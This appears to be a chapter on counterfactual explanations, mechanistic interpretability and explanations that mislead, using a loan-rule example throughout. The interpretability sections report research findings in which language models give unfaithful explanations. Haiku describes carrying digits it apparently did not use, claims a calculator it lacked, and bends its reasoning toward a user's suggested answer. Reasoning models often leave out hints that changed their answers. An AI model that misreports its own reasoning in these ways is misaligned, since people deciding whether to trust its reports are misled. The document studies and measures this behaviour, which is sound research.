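If gender is an input to the model, the lender can change that entry and run the model again, as Wachter and colleagues did with the law students' race. The lender cannot do this if gender is not an input. But suppose the model counts years of unbroken employment, and the applicant stopped work for five years to look after her children. Had she been a man, she might not have stopped, and the model might have approved her. Her gender would then be a but-for cause of the refusal, even though the model never received it.

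To assess that claim, someone has to decide what else would have been different. As a man, she might have chosen another occupation, earned more in the same one or married someone who earned less. *Algorithmic Recourse* includes gender as a variable in its causal model of German credit but does not explain what changing it would involve. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) offers principles for stating the hidden assumptions and choices in counterfactuals about the social world. Stating them would let the applicant and the lender see where they disagree, but it would not settle who is right.

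Race may pose a deeper problem. Baron gives the example of a diamond, which would not be hard if its molecules were not packed in a tight lattice. The lattice doesn't cause the hardness, because being hard consists in having that structure. Some people think race is partly a matter of how a society treats people of a certain ancestry. If they are right, being treated that way is part of what it is to be Black in that society, not an effect of it. We then couldn't even imagine changing a person's race while holding the treatment fixed, and a graph with an arrow from race to treatment would misdescribe their relationship.

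It would still make sense to intervene on something narrower, such as the name on an application, what a loan officer sees or the entry in the race column. If a lender reports that it changed an applicant's race and the decision stayed the same, it has almost certainly changed only the entry in the race column and left the applicant's address, schooling and employment record as they were.

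## Causes inside the network, and the model's own account

All the interventions so far have changed a model's inputs. An analyst who has a network's files can also change a value inside the network and see what happens to the output. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* use such experiments to work out how a network produces its outputs. This approach would add little to an explanation of the three-feature loan rule, because eight test runs show everything the rule does. It could help more when individual inputs mean nothing to people, like the pixels of an X-ray, or when a model could have produced the same output from the same input in different ways.

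### Finding something to change

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers suspect that these networks represent more concepts than they have units, and so spread each concept over many units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) deal with this by training a second network to stand in for part of the first. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given a text, the *prompt*, Haiku computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, and it builds its answers one piece at a time.

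The method has five steps:

1. **Train the stand-in.** Haiku contains *attention* layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and ordinary layers of units. The stand-in learns to reproduce what the ordinary layers compute. It does so with up to 30 million *internal features*, quantities that often correspond to something people can recognise. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero, so that on average about 235 are active for each piece of text.
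2. **Name the internal features.** Researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label.
3. **Trace one prompt.** They put the stand-in in place of the ordinary layers and hold attention at the pattern it had on this prompt. Wherever the stand-in is slightly off, they add a correction term, so that the output exactly matches Haiku's. The contribution of one internal feature s to a later one t is then A = a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. The contributions that reach a feature add up to its total input.
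4. **Prune the result.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Dropping nine in ten of the features and correction terms typically costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.
5. **Test it.** They suppress a group of internal features in the original network and compare the effect with what the trace predicts.

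The last step is essential because the first four describe the stand-in, which could produce the same outputs as Haiku by different means.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku adding 36 and 59, and found two routes running in parallel. In one, internal features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then activated "ends in 5". Haiku answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

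Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for "ends in 6". The last-digit route weakened, the estimate hardly changed, and Haiku answered 98, which is about the right size and has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. The experiments therefore support the separation into two routes better than they support a simple explanation of how Haiku picks the last digit.

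When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how it produced 95 in this conversation too, and found the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku learned to describe addition from explanations in its training texts but learned to add through the adjustment of its parameters, and nothing forced the two to match. Haiku's reply justifies the answer well, because carrying the 1 does show that the sum is 95. It appears to be an unfaithful explanation of how Haiku got the answer, although the trace is incomplete and can't rule out carrying somewhere in the network.

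In another example, the researchers described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had it name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. According to the trace, the details of her case activated internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. Her pregnancy contributed most, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders it had also represented internally.

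Changing the description could have shown that the pregnancy mattered to the answer, but not that it mattered through a particular diagnosis, which is what a doctor would want to check. On this prompt, tracing the network's internal activity gave a better explanation than any list of input features could. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and they describe the trace as only a partial account of what was active.

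### How much of the computation a trace recovers

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a *causal-mechanistic* explanation as one that leads from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. No published trace of Haiku meets that standard. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these traces capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms. Their estimate is rough because they chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying.

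Ameisen and colleagues measured more exactly how well the stand-in matches the original. For a smaller language model with 18 layers, the stand-in without correction terms predicted the same next piece of text as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. For Haiku, the best stand-in reproduced the ordinary layers with an average error of 21.7 per cent. The correction terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. When Haiku refused a request in scrambled spelling for a password-stealing program, the trace for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, so the researchers could not find where the refusal had started.

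The method also does not explain why attention moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chose B. The trace attributed this to an internal feature that is active after "(B)", but did not show how the network had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. This gap matters for explaining decisions, since a decision is often a choice from a short list. If a lender asked a language model to answer "approve" or "refuse", the trace might also fail to show why the model chose one over the other.

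Even where a trace is informative, the stand-in predicts the effects of a change in one layer reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grow over many layers. A LessWrong post, *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, reports that in a toy network whose workings were known in advance, this kind of stand-in could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. The penalty that keeps most internal features at zero can encourage this. The post has only preliminary evidence of the same fault in real language models. If the fault is common there, a trace that shows an intermediate step, like the preeclampsia diagnosis, is safer to trust than one that shows none.

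Researchers outside the company that developed the method now use it too. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended it. Replication makes it less likely that the results are due to one laboratory's software, but the gaps come from the method itself, so other laboratories will find them too.

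### What it means for a network to carry out an algorithm

The trace of 36 + 59 supports the claim that Haiku adds by estimating the size of the sum and looking up the last digit. Researchers usually make such claims exact using *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

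Suppose the lender runs its three-feature rule on a network. The network might count the 1s for income and debt and then factor in age, or it might count those for debt and age and then factor in income.

| | Income and debt first | Debt and age first |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variable | c = I + D | d = D + A |
| Final step | Approve if c + A is at least 2 | Approve if I + d is at least 2 |
| Value for an applicant with I=1, D=1, A=0 | c = 2 | d = 1 |
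| Refused applicant's outcome if she gets this value | Approved (2 + 0) | Refused (0 + 1) |

Both algorithms give the right answer for all eight applicants, so no test on the inputs can tell them apart. The last row shows a test that distinguishes them by changing the activity inside the network. The analyst runs the network on the applicant with sufficient income and low debt, and records the activity at the place where she thinks the network stores c. Then she runs it on the refused applicant, overwrites the activity at the same place with the recorded activity, and checks the decision. If that place stores c, the network should now approve. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and the *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

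The refused applicant may not care which of the two algorithms the network uses, because the same changes to her features would have got her the loan under either. The difference matters more to an engineer who wants to repair the network, or to someone who claims that it used a particular concept to reach a decision.

A perfect match does not guarantee a useful explanation either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". The specialist's printout of the adult applicant's refusal is one such interpretation.

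### Many accounts of the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the tests identify only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its *circuits*, the parts that still connect inputs to output when everything else is removed.

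In a network with six hidden units, researchers found 85 circuits that each computed the right answer on their own. On average, they found 535.8 ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that fitted the units' activity, which makes more than 45,000 interpretations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network could carry them out. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

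As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of accounts from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one account. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer units were idle, but the number stopped falling at about four tasks.

Some of these accounts conflict less than they appear to from the numbers. A circuit passes the tests if it can produce the output on its own. That makes it similar to a sufficient reason, and one outcome can have several sufficient reasons. Two accounts do conflict when they assign different functions to the same units or describe different intermediate steps. In that case, anyone who reports one of them as *the* way the network reached its output is claiming more than the tests support.

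Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. That will satisfy an engineer, but two incompatible accounts can't both answer a person who asks what produced her outcome. Another reply is to prefer the simplest account. They doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm, and in their experiments this preference still left more than one candidate. They see more promise in requiring an account to cover every part of the network and to justify, causally, whatever it leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of test.

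A unique explanation may also be too much to ask for. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that networks this small may be a poor guide to large language models, but they add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why it would.

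### Matching any algorithm to any network

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised an older version of this worry. They argued that on a naive definition of computing, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, because one can always invent a mapping from its states to the steps of a program. Causal abstraction has causal requirements, but they are not enough to block such arguments. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), people have generally presumed that causal requirements would block them.

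Networks often spread a concept over many units, so an analyst can't always find a variable in one place. She therefore transforms a layer's activity into new coordinates, makes the swap there and transforms the result back. Most researchers allow only linear transformations, which amount to rotating the space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted transformations, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under these assumptions:

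- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- Every layer can still lead to every possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct outputs.

If every input leaves a distinct pattern of activity, a flexible enough transformation can identify the input from the pattern, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select activity that makes the network produce that output. The transformation is then carrying out the algorithm, so the match between the network's output and the algorithm's gives no information about how the network works by itself.

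In practice, even the last assumption was unnecessary. In Sutter and colleagues' task, a language model reads, for instance, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names occur and picks a name accordingly. With non-linear transformations, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models that still had random parameters and could not do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet one of the more complex transformations matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage.

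One response is to allow only linear transformations. These came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, as they should if the test is meaningful. But the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not store all of them that way. An analyst who keeps the restriction may therefore miss what the network is doing, but without it she may find whatever she looks for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a compromise.

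Another reply is that the theorem relies on extreme overfitting. It shows that a suitable transformation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is a fair objection to the proof but a weaker one to the experiments, where the researchers measured accuracy on examples kept out of the transformations' training. A simple precaution is to run every such analysis on an untrained copy of the network as well. If the algorithm matches the copy equally well, the match is no evidence about the trained network.

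The traces of Haiku are less vulnerable to this problem because Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the internal features before measuring the effects of suppressing them, and did not train a new transformation for each hypothesis. Other accounts may still pass the same tests.

### The reasons that language models state

Tracing requires the network's files, specialists and a lot of time, whereas anyone can ask a language model for its reasons. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Because each new word depends on the words before it, this reasoning can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. That doesn't establish whether the reasoning contributed to the answer in a given case.

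Lindsey and colleagues compared three of Haiku's chains of thought with traces of its internal computation. In the first, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it worked out the root of 64, as it had written. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, but it had none, and the trace showed only what looked like a guess. In the third, the user also wrote that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the trace showed that Haiku divided 4 by 5 and reported the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

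To confirm this, the researchers changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning changed each time to end at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, it kept arriving at the correct root. This check changes only the prompt, so people without access to the network could run it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used a similar check on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user believed a certain answer was right. They then looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint. The hint passes the but-for test in these cases, except for some switches that would have happened by chance, which the researchers corrected for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent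 of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rate of mentions at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The hints were also artificial, and a model that leaves out a hint may still have used its written reasoning to reach the answer. But the figures show that a chain of thought can omit a factor that changed the answer. An applicant who read a model's reasoning for refusing her therefore could not conclude that a fact had no influence just because the reasoning didn't mention it.

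In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test a language model's explanations without planting hints. They use a second language model to identify the concepts in a question, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed. From the answers, they estimate how much each concept influences the model and compare this with the concepts its explanations cite. Some explanations hid the influence of a social stereotype, and some answers to medical questions were misleading about which evidence had mattered. If a lender used a language model to read application letters, an auditor could change the applicant's age and see whether the decision changed while the stated reason remained "heavy debt". However, the method partly pools results from similar questions to get stable estimates, so it is more reliable for the model's general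 behaviour than for its decision about one applicant.

### Access to its own states

There is some evidence that language models' reports about themselves draw partly on what happens inside them, although Haiku's account of its addition could suggest that they only repeat what people usually say about such tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found internal features in Haiku that favour replying that it can't answer. These are active by default when someone asks a question, but features for familiar names and for questions with known answers suppress them. When Haiku says that it doesn't know who somebody is, the reply therefore depends on an internal signal of whether the name is familiar. The ability is limited, because recognising a familiar name is much easier than identifying what caused an answer.

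Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to a language model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. He could therefore compare the model's report with a known fact about its internal state, which studies of introspection usually lack. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings, and almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been injected.

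In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity from before the reply, it more often answered that it had meant the word, and made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text of the conversation. But the reason was false, like the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had in fact rejected.

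## Fabricated and selective explanations

Nobody had anything to gain from the language model's false reason for writing "bread". A lender that explains its own refusals may have a lot to gain from a misleading explanation, because the applicant could use an honest one to complain or sue. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such a situation adversarial, meaning that the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Having several explanations to choose from helps engineers debug their own company's model, because they all want the most informative one, but in an adversarial setting it lets the provider pick the one that is hardest to challenge.

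### Four kinds of misleading explanation

The refused applicant has 0 for income, debt and age, and she needed two 1s to be approved. The lender could mislead her in at least four ways.

| Kind | What the lender writes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | "You would have got the loan with sufficient income." | It is false, and the lender knows it. |
| Mistaken | The same sentence | It is false, but the lender believes it, because its explanation software still uses an old income-only rule. |
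| Selective | "You would have got the loan with sufficient income and low debt." | It is true, but the lender chose it to keep her age out of the letter. |
| Empty but reassuring | "Our system carefully assessed all the relevant information." | It tells her almost nothing, but it sounds like an account of the decision. |

A *fabricated explanation* gives a false account of what produced the outcome. The mistaken letter gives the same false account in the same words, so it misleads the applicant just as much, and she can't tell the two apart. The difference still matters for blame and for whether the error is fixed, since a lender that has made an honest mistake will probably correct it when someone points it out.

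A *selective explanation* is true, but the provider chose it to hide another that matters more. Age counts no more than income under the lender's rule, but it matters more to this applicant because it is the only feature she might have grounds to challenge. Goethals and colleagues mostly study this kind of manipulation, in which the provider knowingly picks a technically correct explanation that serves its own interests. They also mention padded explanations, which contain superfluous features. For example, a letter could truthfully say that the applicant would have got the loan with sufficient income, low debt and a different telephone number.

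Lawyers in particular worry about empty explanations. Bordt and colleagues quote Edwards and Veale's warning about a "transparency fallacy", in which explaining becomes a box-ticking exercise that looks like compliance but is of no value to the person affected. Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier on breast-cancer data, where it reached 96 per cent accuracy, and trained it again on the same data with random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. Both explanations may have been faithful to their models, but a reader who took a neat chart as a sign that the model had learned something about cancer would have been wrong about the one trained on random labels.

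*Fairwashing* means giving people the false impression that a model is fair. A lender can do this with either a fabricated or a selective explanation. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that explanations can make unfair models look much fairer while still matching most of their decisions, and that this is difficult to detect. Goethals and colleagues review other work showing that providers can manipulate attributions, heatmaps and counterfactuals to make biased models look harmless.

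### A lender that never mentions age

The lender can send selective letters for years without writing anything false. Its rule refuses four kinds of applicant, and for each kind, at least one of the smallest changes that would reverse the refusal does not involve age.

| Refused applicant | Smallest changes that would get the loan | Smallest changes that leave age out |
|---|---|---|
| I=0, D=0, A=0 | I and D, I and A, or D and A | I and D |
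| I=1, D=0, A=0 | D or A | D |
| I=0, D=1, A=0 | I or A | I |
| I=0, D=0, A=1 | I or D | I or D |

The lender could even send all four applicants the same explanation. "You would have got the loan with sufficient income and low debt" is true of each of them, although the last would have needed only one of the two. If refused applicants compared these letters, they would probably conclude that the lender requires both and ignores age, and nothing in the letters would contradict this. The evidence against it comes from successful applicants, such as someone with high debt who got a loan because she had sufficient income and was far from retirement, but she has no reason to compare her case with theirs.

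A lender is easier to catch if it always reports a smallest change that would have reversed the decision. It might tell the last applicant that she needed only sufficient income, and tell the first that she needed low debt as well. The two differ only in age, so anyone who saw both letters and both records could work out that age affects the decision.

Providers have motives other than avoiding lawsuits. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) considers placing advertisements next to explanations, so that a job applicant told that knowing Python would have helped might also see an advertisement for a Python course. An employer that earned money this way would have a reason to choose whichever true explanation sold the most courses. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that favours one group by telling its members to borrow slightly less, while telling others to earn far more. Each piece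 of advice could be correct, and the model could be fair. They add that a provider might have a good reason to select explanations, such as avoiding reinforcing a stereotype, but they doubt that it should have the authority to decide this alone.

### Cherry-picking

Judging that a provider reported the wrong explanation requires a standard for the right one. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, judge the explanation against the provider's own procedure. In their example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob says he prefers explanations that change few features. He tells Alice she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. But she would also have got it if she had been a man, which changes only one feature. Bob went against his stated preference in order to hide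 the role of gender.

The general definition starts from a set of models F and a set of explanation methods M. For a case x, the admissible explanations are

E(x) = { m(f, x) : f in F, m in M },

that is, everything that some allowed method produces for some allowed model. A *utility function* scores each of these explanations, for instance by counting how few features it changes. The provider ranks them by score and breaks ties by a fixed rule. An explanation is *cherry-picked* if it does not come first. Hinns and colleagues assume that the procedure is sound and that the provider fixed it without regard to the results.

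This definition doesn't mention intent, so a provider could cherry-pick by accident. It also excludes some deliberate selection. Suppose the lender ranks explanations by how few changes they require, and breaks ties by preferring income to debt and debt to age. For the refused applicant, three explanations tie, and "income and debt" comes first. The same tie-break keeps age out of the letters to the other three kinds of refused applicant, so the lender never mentions age but, under this definition, never cherry-picks. Hinns and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They say that ties do not imply cherry-picking, but that frequent ties cast doubt on whether the procedure is sound.

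A provider can also choose its standard after seeing the explanations. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because the provider omits part of what it did. They give the example of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One explanation changes two features, her gender and her income. Another changes three, giving her a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age. The provider would choose the gender explanation if its standard were the fewest changes. If it instead put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and chose the shortest straight-line distance, it would choose the other explanation, which has a distance of 1.025 rather than 1.044. Both standards are common and look reasonable, so the provider can announce the one that gives the result it wants.

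### What an auditor can find

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for an outside auditor.

| Level of access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The stated models, methods and ranking, with code and random seeds | Rerun the procedure and check that the reported explanation comes first |
| Partial procedural access | Only some of these, for example no seeds or no model | Estimate what the procedure could have produced |
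| Explanation-only access | The reported explanations | Look for contradictions among them |

Even with full access, an auditor can check only what the provider discloses. If the provider tried five explanation procedures and disclosed one, the auditor can confirm that the explanations follow from that procedure but not that the provider tried no others.

The researchers tested full access on the Adult dataset, a set of American census records. Their provider used DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals partly at random, and ran it with ten seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to report the candidate closest to the person's own record, the auditor could see that some reported explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to report the candidate with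 the fewest changes, an audit of the first 10 people showed no discrepancy, but an audit of the first 100 found 8 people for whom a candidate with fewer changes existed.

If discrepancies like these occur at random in 8 per cent of cases, an audit of 10 people has about a 43 per cent chance of finding none. An auditor would need to check 36 people for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is a small number for a regulator, so this part of the result mainly supports larger audits. However, in the other 92 per cent of cases, the auditor knows only that no candidate explanation scored better than the reported one. The provider may still have passed over a candidate that changed the same number of features and revealed the role of sex.

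For partial access, Hinns and colleagues asked whether secretly restricting the features makes explanations noticeably worse to an auditor. They compared 100 pairs of runs with the same seeds, all explaining the same 500 decisions. In each pair, DiCE could change any feature in one run and only the non-sensitive ones in the other. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones.

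This is possible because DiCE stops at the first combination of changes that reverses the decision, rather than searching for the best explanation. It replaces randomly chosen features with values from other people's records, starting with one feature at a time. With fewer features to try, it may reach a short explanation sooner. Explanations also varied more between versions of DiCE than between repeated runs of one version, which gives a provider more room to choose among them.

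Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, but the figure of 25 suggests something weaker. If restriction made no difference to the number of changes, the restricted run should have come out ahead in about half of the pairs, so an auditor who could run many pairs would probably notice a pattern. But one who has only a single set of explanations and doesn't know the seeds can't tell from the average number of changes whether the provider removed some features or just had an unlucky run.

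### Why the proof needs unlimited choice

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor with explanation-only access cannot detect cherry-picking if every possible model and explanation method is allowed. For any explanation, some model and method would then produce it, so E(x) contains every possible explanation. To show that the reported explanation ranks first, the auditor would have to rule out a better one anywhere in this set. If the ranking is also unrestricted, no general procedure can do this.

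The proof does not apply when these choices are limited. If the lender commits to one model and one method with a fixed seed, E(x) contains a single explanation. Even without such a commitment, a person's possible explanations are usually finite because computers store numbers with limited precision, though there may be far too many to list. Cherry-picking is also much easier to prove than to rule out. A single better explanation proves it, and an auditor who has one can verify it immediately, but ruling it out may require checking every possible explanation.

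An auditor who sees only a provider's letters can still expose it if the models it may use are limited. Hinns and colleagues describe the flexibility of a family of models by its *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest n for which the family can label some set of n cases in every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. For flat boundaries with two freely varying features, it is three. Suppose a lender approves women who earn more than €50,000 and men who earn €50,000 or less. It writes to low-earning women that a higher income would have got them the loan, and to high-earning men that a lower income would have. No weighted sum of gender and income can produce both letters, because extra income would always push the decision in the same direction. If the lender claimed to use such a sum, the auditor could tell from the letters alone that it had misdescribed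 its procedure.

In practice, omission is a bigger obstacle than the theorem. A bank could try many models and methods, keep the combination that looked best, and state only that one simple model and one method. Its letters could still be perfectly consistent with both.

### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who gave the retirement and debt counterfactuals for the 65-year-old, also describe how a search can become biased without anyone planning to deceive. They call this *explanation hacking*, after *p-hacking* in the social sciences. A researcher who p-hacks keeps collecting data or changing which variables to compare until a result counts as statistically significant. Researchers may do this "intentionally, or not", because each decision can seem sensible at the time. Together, these decisions make false findings much more likely.

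A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so somebody has to filter them. Researchers in explainable AI generally think explanations should suit the interests of the people who use them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh see a danger in this, because people who look for an explanation their audience wants to hear tend to find one. A company could also give customers, regulators and its own managers different, even conflicting, explanations of the same decision.

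Suppose the lender surveys its applicants and learns that they want advice they can follow. Its designers therefore exclude age, sex and race, which applicants cannot change, from its explanations. Later they also drop any kind of explanation that leads to many complaints. The letters are now the same as those of a lender that set out to hide its use of age. They are not mistaken, since every statement is true, and they are not quite selective in the sense defined above, because nobody chose the explanations to hide anything.

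Just as a provider can search among several valid counterfactual explanations, a lender can search among Shapley values by trying different comparison applicants. Bordt and colleagues add that a provider can also choose the attribution method and its settings. This makes it hard to accept Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's suggestion that the problem is unique to counterfactual methods and that other methods fail differently, for example when someone adds noise to the input.

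*X Hacking* (2024) describes a search over models. Because many models can be about equally accurate, automated tools make it easy to find one with the explanation somebody wants, and the paper says this can happen "deliberately or not". A pharmaceutical company might look for a model that shows no link between its drug and harmful effects. Our lender could likewise replace the three-feature rule with the equally accurate income-only rule. If it made its decisions with the new rule, an explanation that left out age would be faithful and the applicant would have no complaint about it. The lender would be deceptive only if it cited the explanation as evidence that age has nothing to do with default. Searching over counterfactuals is different because the model still uses age while the letters leave it out.

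### Does the method make misleading people easier?

These works support a general argument against counterfactual explanations:

1. One decision has many true counterfactuals.
2. The provider chooses which to report.
3. The recipient cannot see the others.
4. Therefore, counterfactual explanations make it easier to mislead people.

A decision usually does have many counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person in a dataset of German credit records with 20 features. Goethals and colleagues compared several methods on one refused applicant from an Australian dataset. One method changed only the applicant's other investments, another only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another all 14 features. But the number of counterfactuals depends on the model and the case. If our lender required all three 1s, the applicant with three 0s would have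 exactly one counterfactual, and it would include age.

The law partly determines how freely a provider can choose its explanation. An American lender that leaves out a principal reason breaks the rules, even if the rest of its letter is true. But the rules also require it to select which reasons to give. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that both kinds of explanation highlight some features and withhold others. Lenders were selecting explanations this way long before counterfactuals were proposed for machine learning. Such a legal duty works best when some features clearly matter most, and it leaves lenders more discretion when a network's decision is spread across dozens of them.

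Recipients normally see only their own letter. They could pool their letters, but the example of the four refused applicants shows that this helps only if the letters vary in the right way. Bordt and colleagues add that people learn whom to trust by testing explanations over many encounters. A customer who asks a bank for one loan has no such history with the bank, which risks little by disappointing her.

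Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a comparison: easier than with what?

#### Compared with no explanation

A true counterfactual gives the applicant information, and for a small rule we can measure how much. If she knows the three features and knows that an extra 1 never counts against anyone, 19 possible rules would have refused her, including one that refuses everybody.

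| What the lender tells her | Rules still possible | Rules among these that ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it refused her | 19 | 5 |
| Income and debt together would have been enough | 13 | 4 |
| The same, and that no single change would have been enough | 4 | 1 |
| All three pairs, and that no single change would have been enough | 1 | 0 |

The letter about income and debt rules out six of the 19 possible rules, but it barely changes the share that ignore age, which rises from 26 per cent (5 of 19) to 31 per cent (4 of 13). If she knows that no single change would have worked, the share is 25 per cent. By this count, she has no good reason to think that the lender ignored her age.

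She may think so anyway. In ordinary conversation, people who ask why something happened expect to hear what mattered, and they take silence about a factor as a sign that it didn't matter. A lender that sends a selective letter exploits this expectation. Without a letter, she would at least know that she hadn't received an explanation, and she might ask about her age. Neither Sullivan and Kasirzadeh nor Hinns and colleagues ran experiments with people to test whether such letters make applicants less suspicious.

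Whether the selective letter is better than silence therefore depends on what she needs. If she only wants a loan, the letter is useful, unlike silence. If she has a claim for age discrimination, she may lose it because the letter persuades her that there is nothing to investigate. But the letter also gives her a written statement from the lender, which a lawyer could later compare with the rule.

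The argument is weaker for fabricated explanations. Lenders could always lie about their reasons, even without software. A false counterfactual is a risky lie, because anyone who can submit one altered application to the model can refute it. A dishonest lender therefore has a reason to pick selectively from the many true counterfactuals instead of inventing a false one.

#### Compared with feature attributions

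Attributions also leave the provider plenty of choice, because attribution methods often disagree with each other and can disagree with counterfactuals. In a hiring example from *Monetizing Explainable AI*, an employer could report the counterfactual, that learning Python would have changed the decision, or an attribution that ranks Python below features that might not have changed it.

Counterfactuals make it easier for a provider to select explanations case by case. Goethals and colleagues note that a provider who switched between types of explanation from one person to the next might attract attention, because a chart of each feature's share in the decision looks very different from a sentence about income. Two counterfactuals look alike whichever features they mention. A lender that wants to play down age can also leave it out of a counterfactual entirely. Attributions usually assign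 a number to every feature, so the lender would have to print a zero next to age, and the applicant could ask what it meant.

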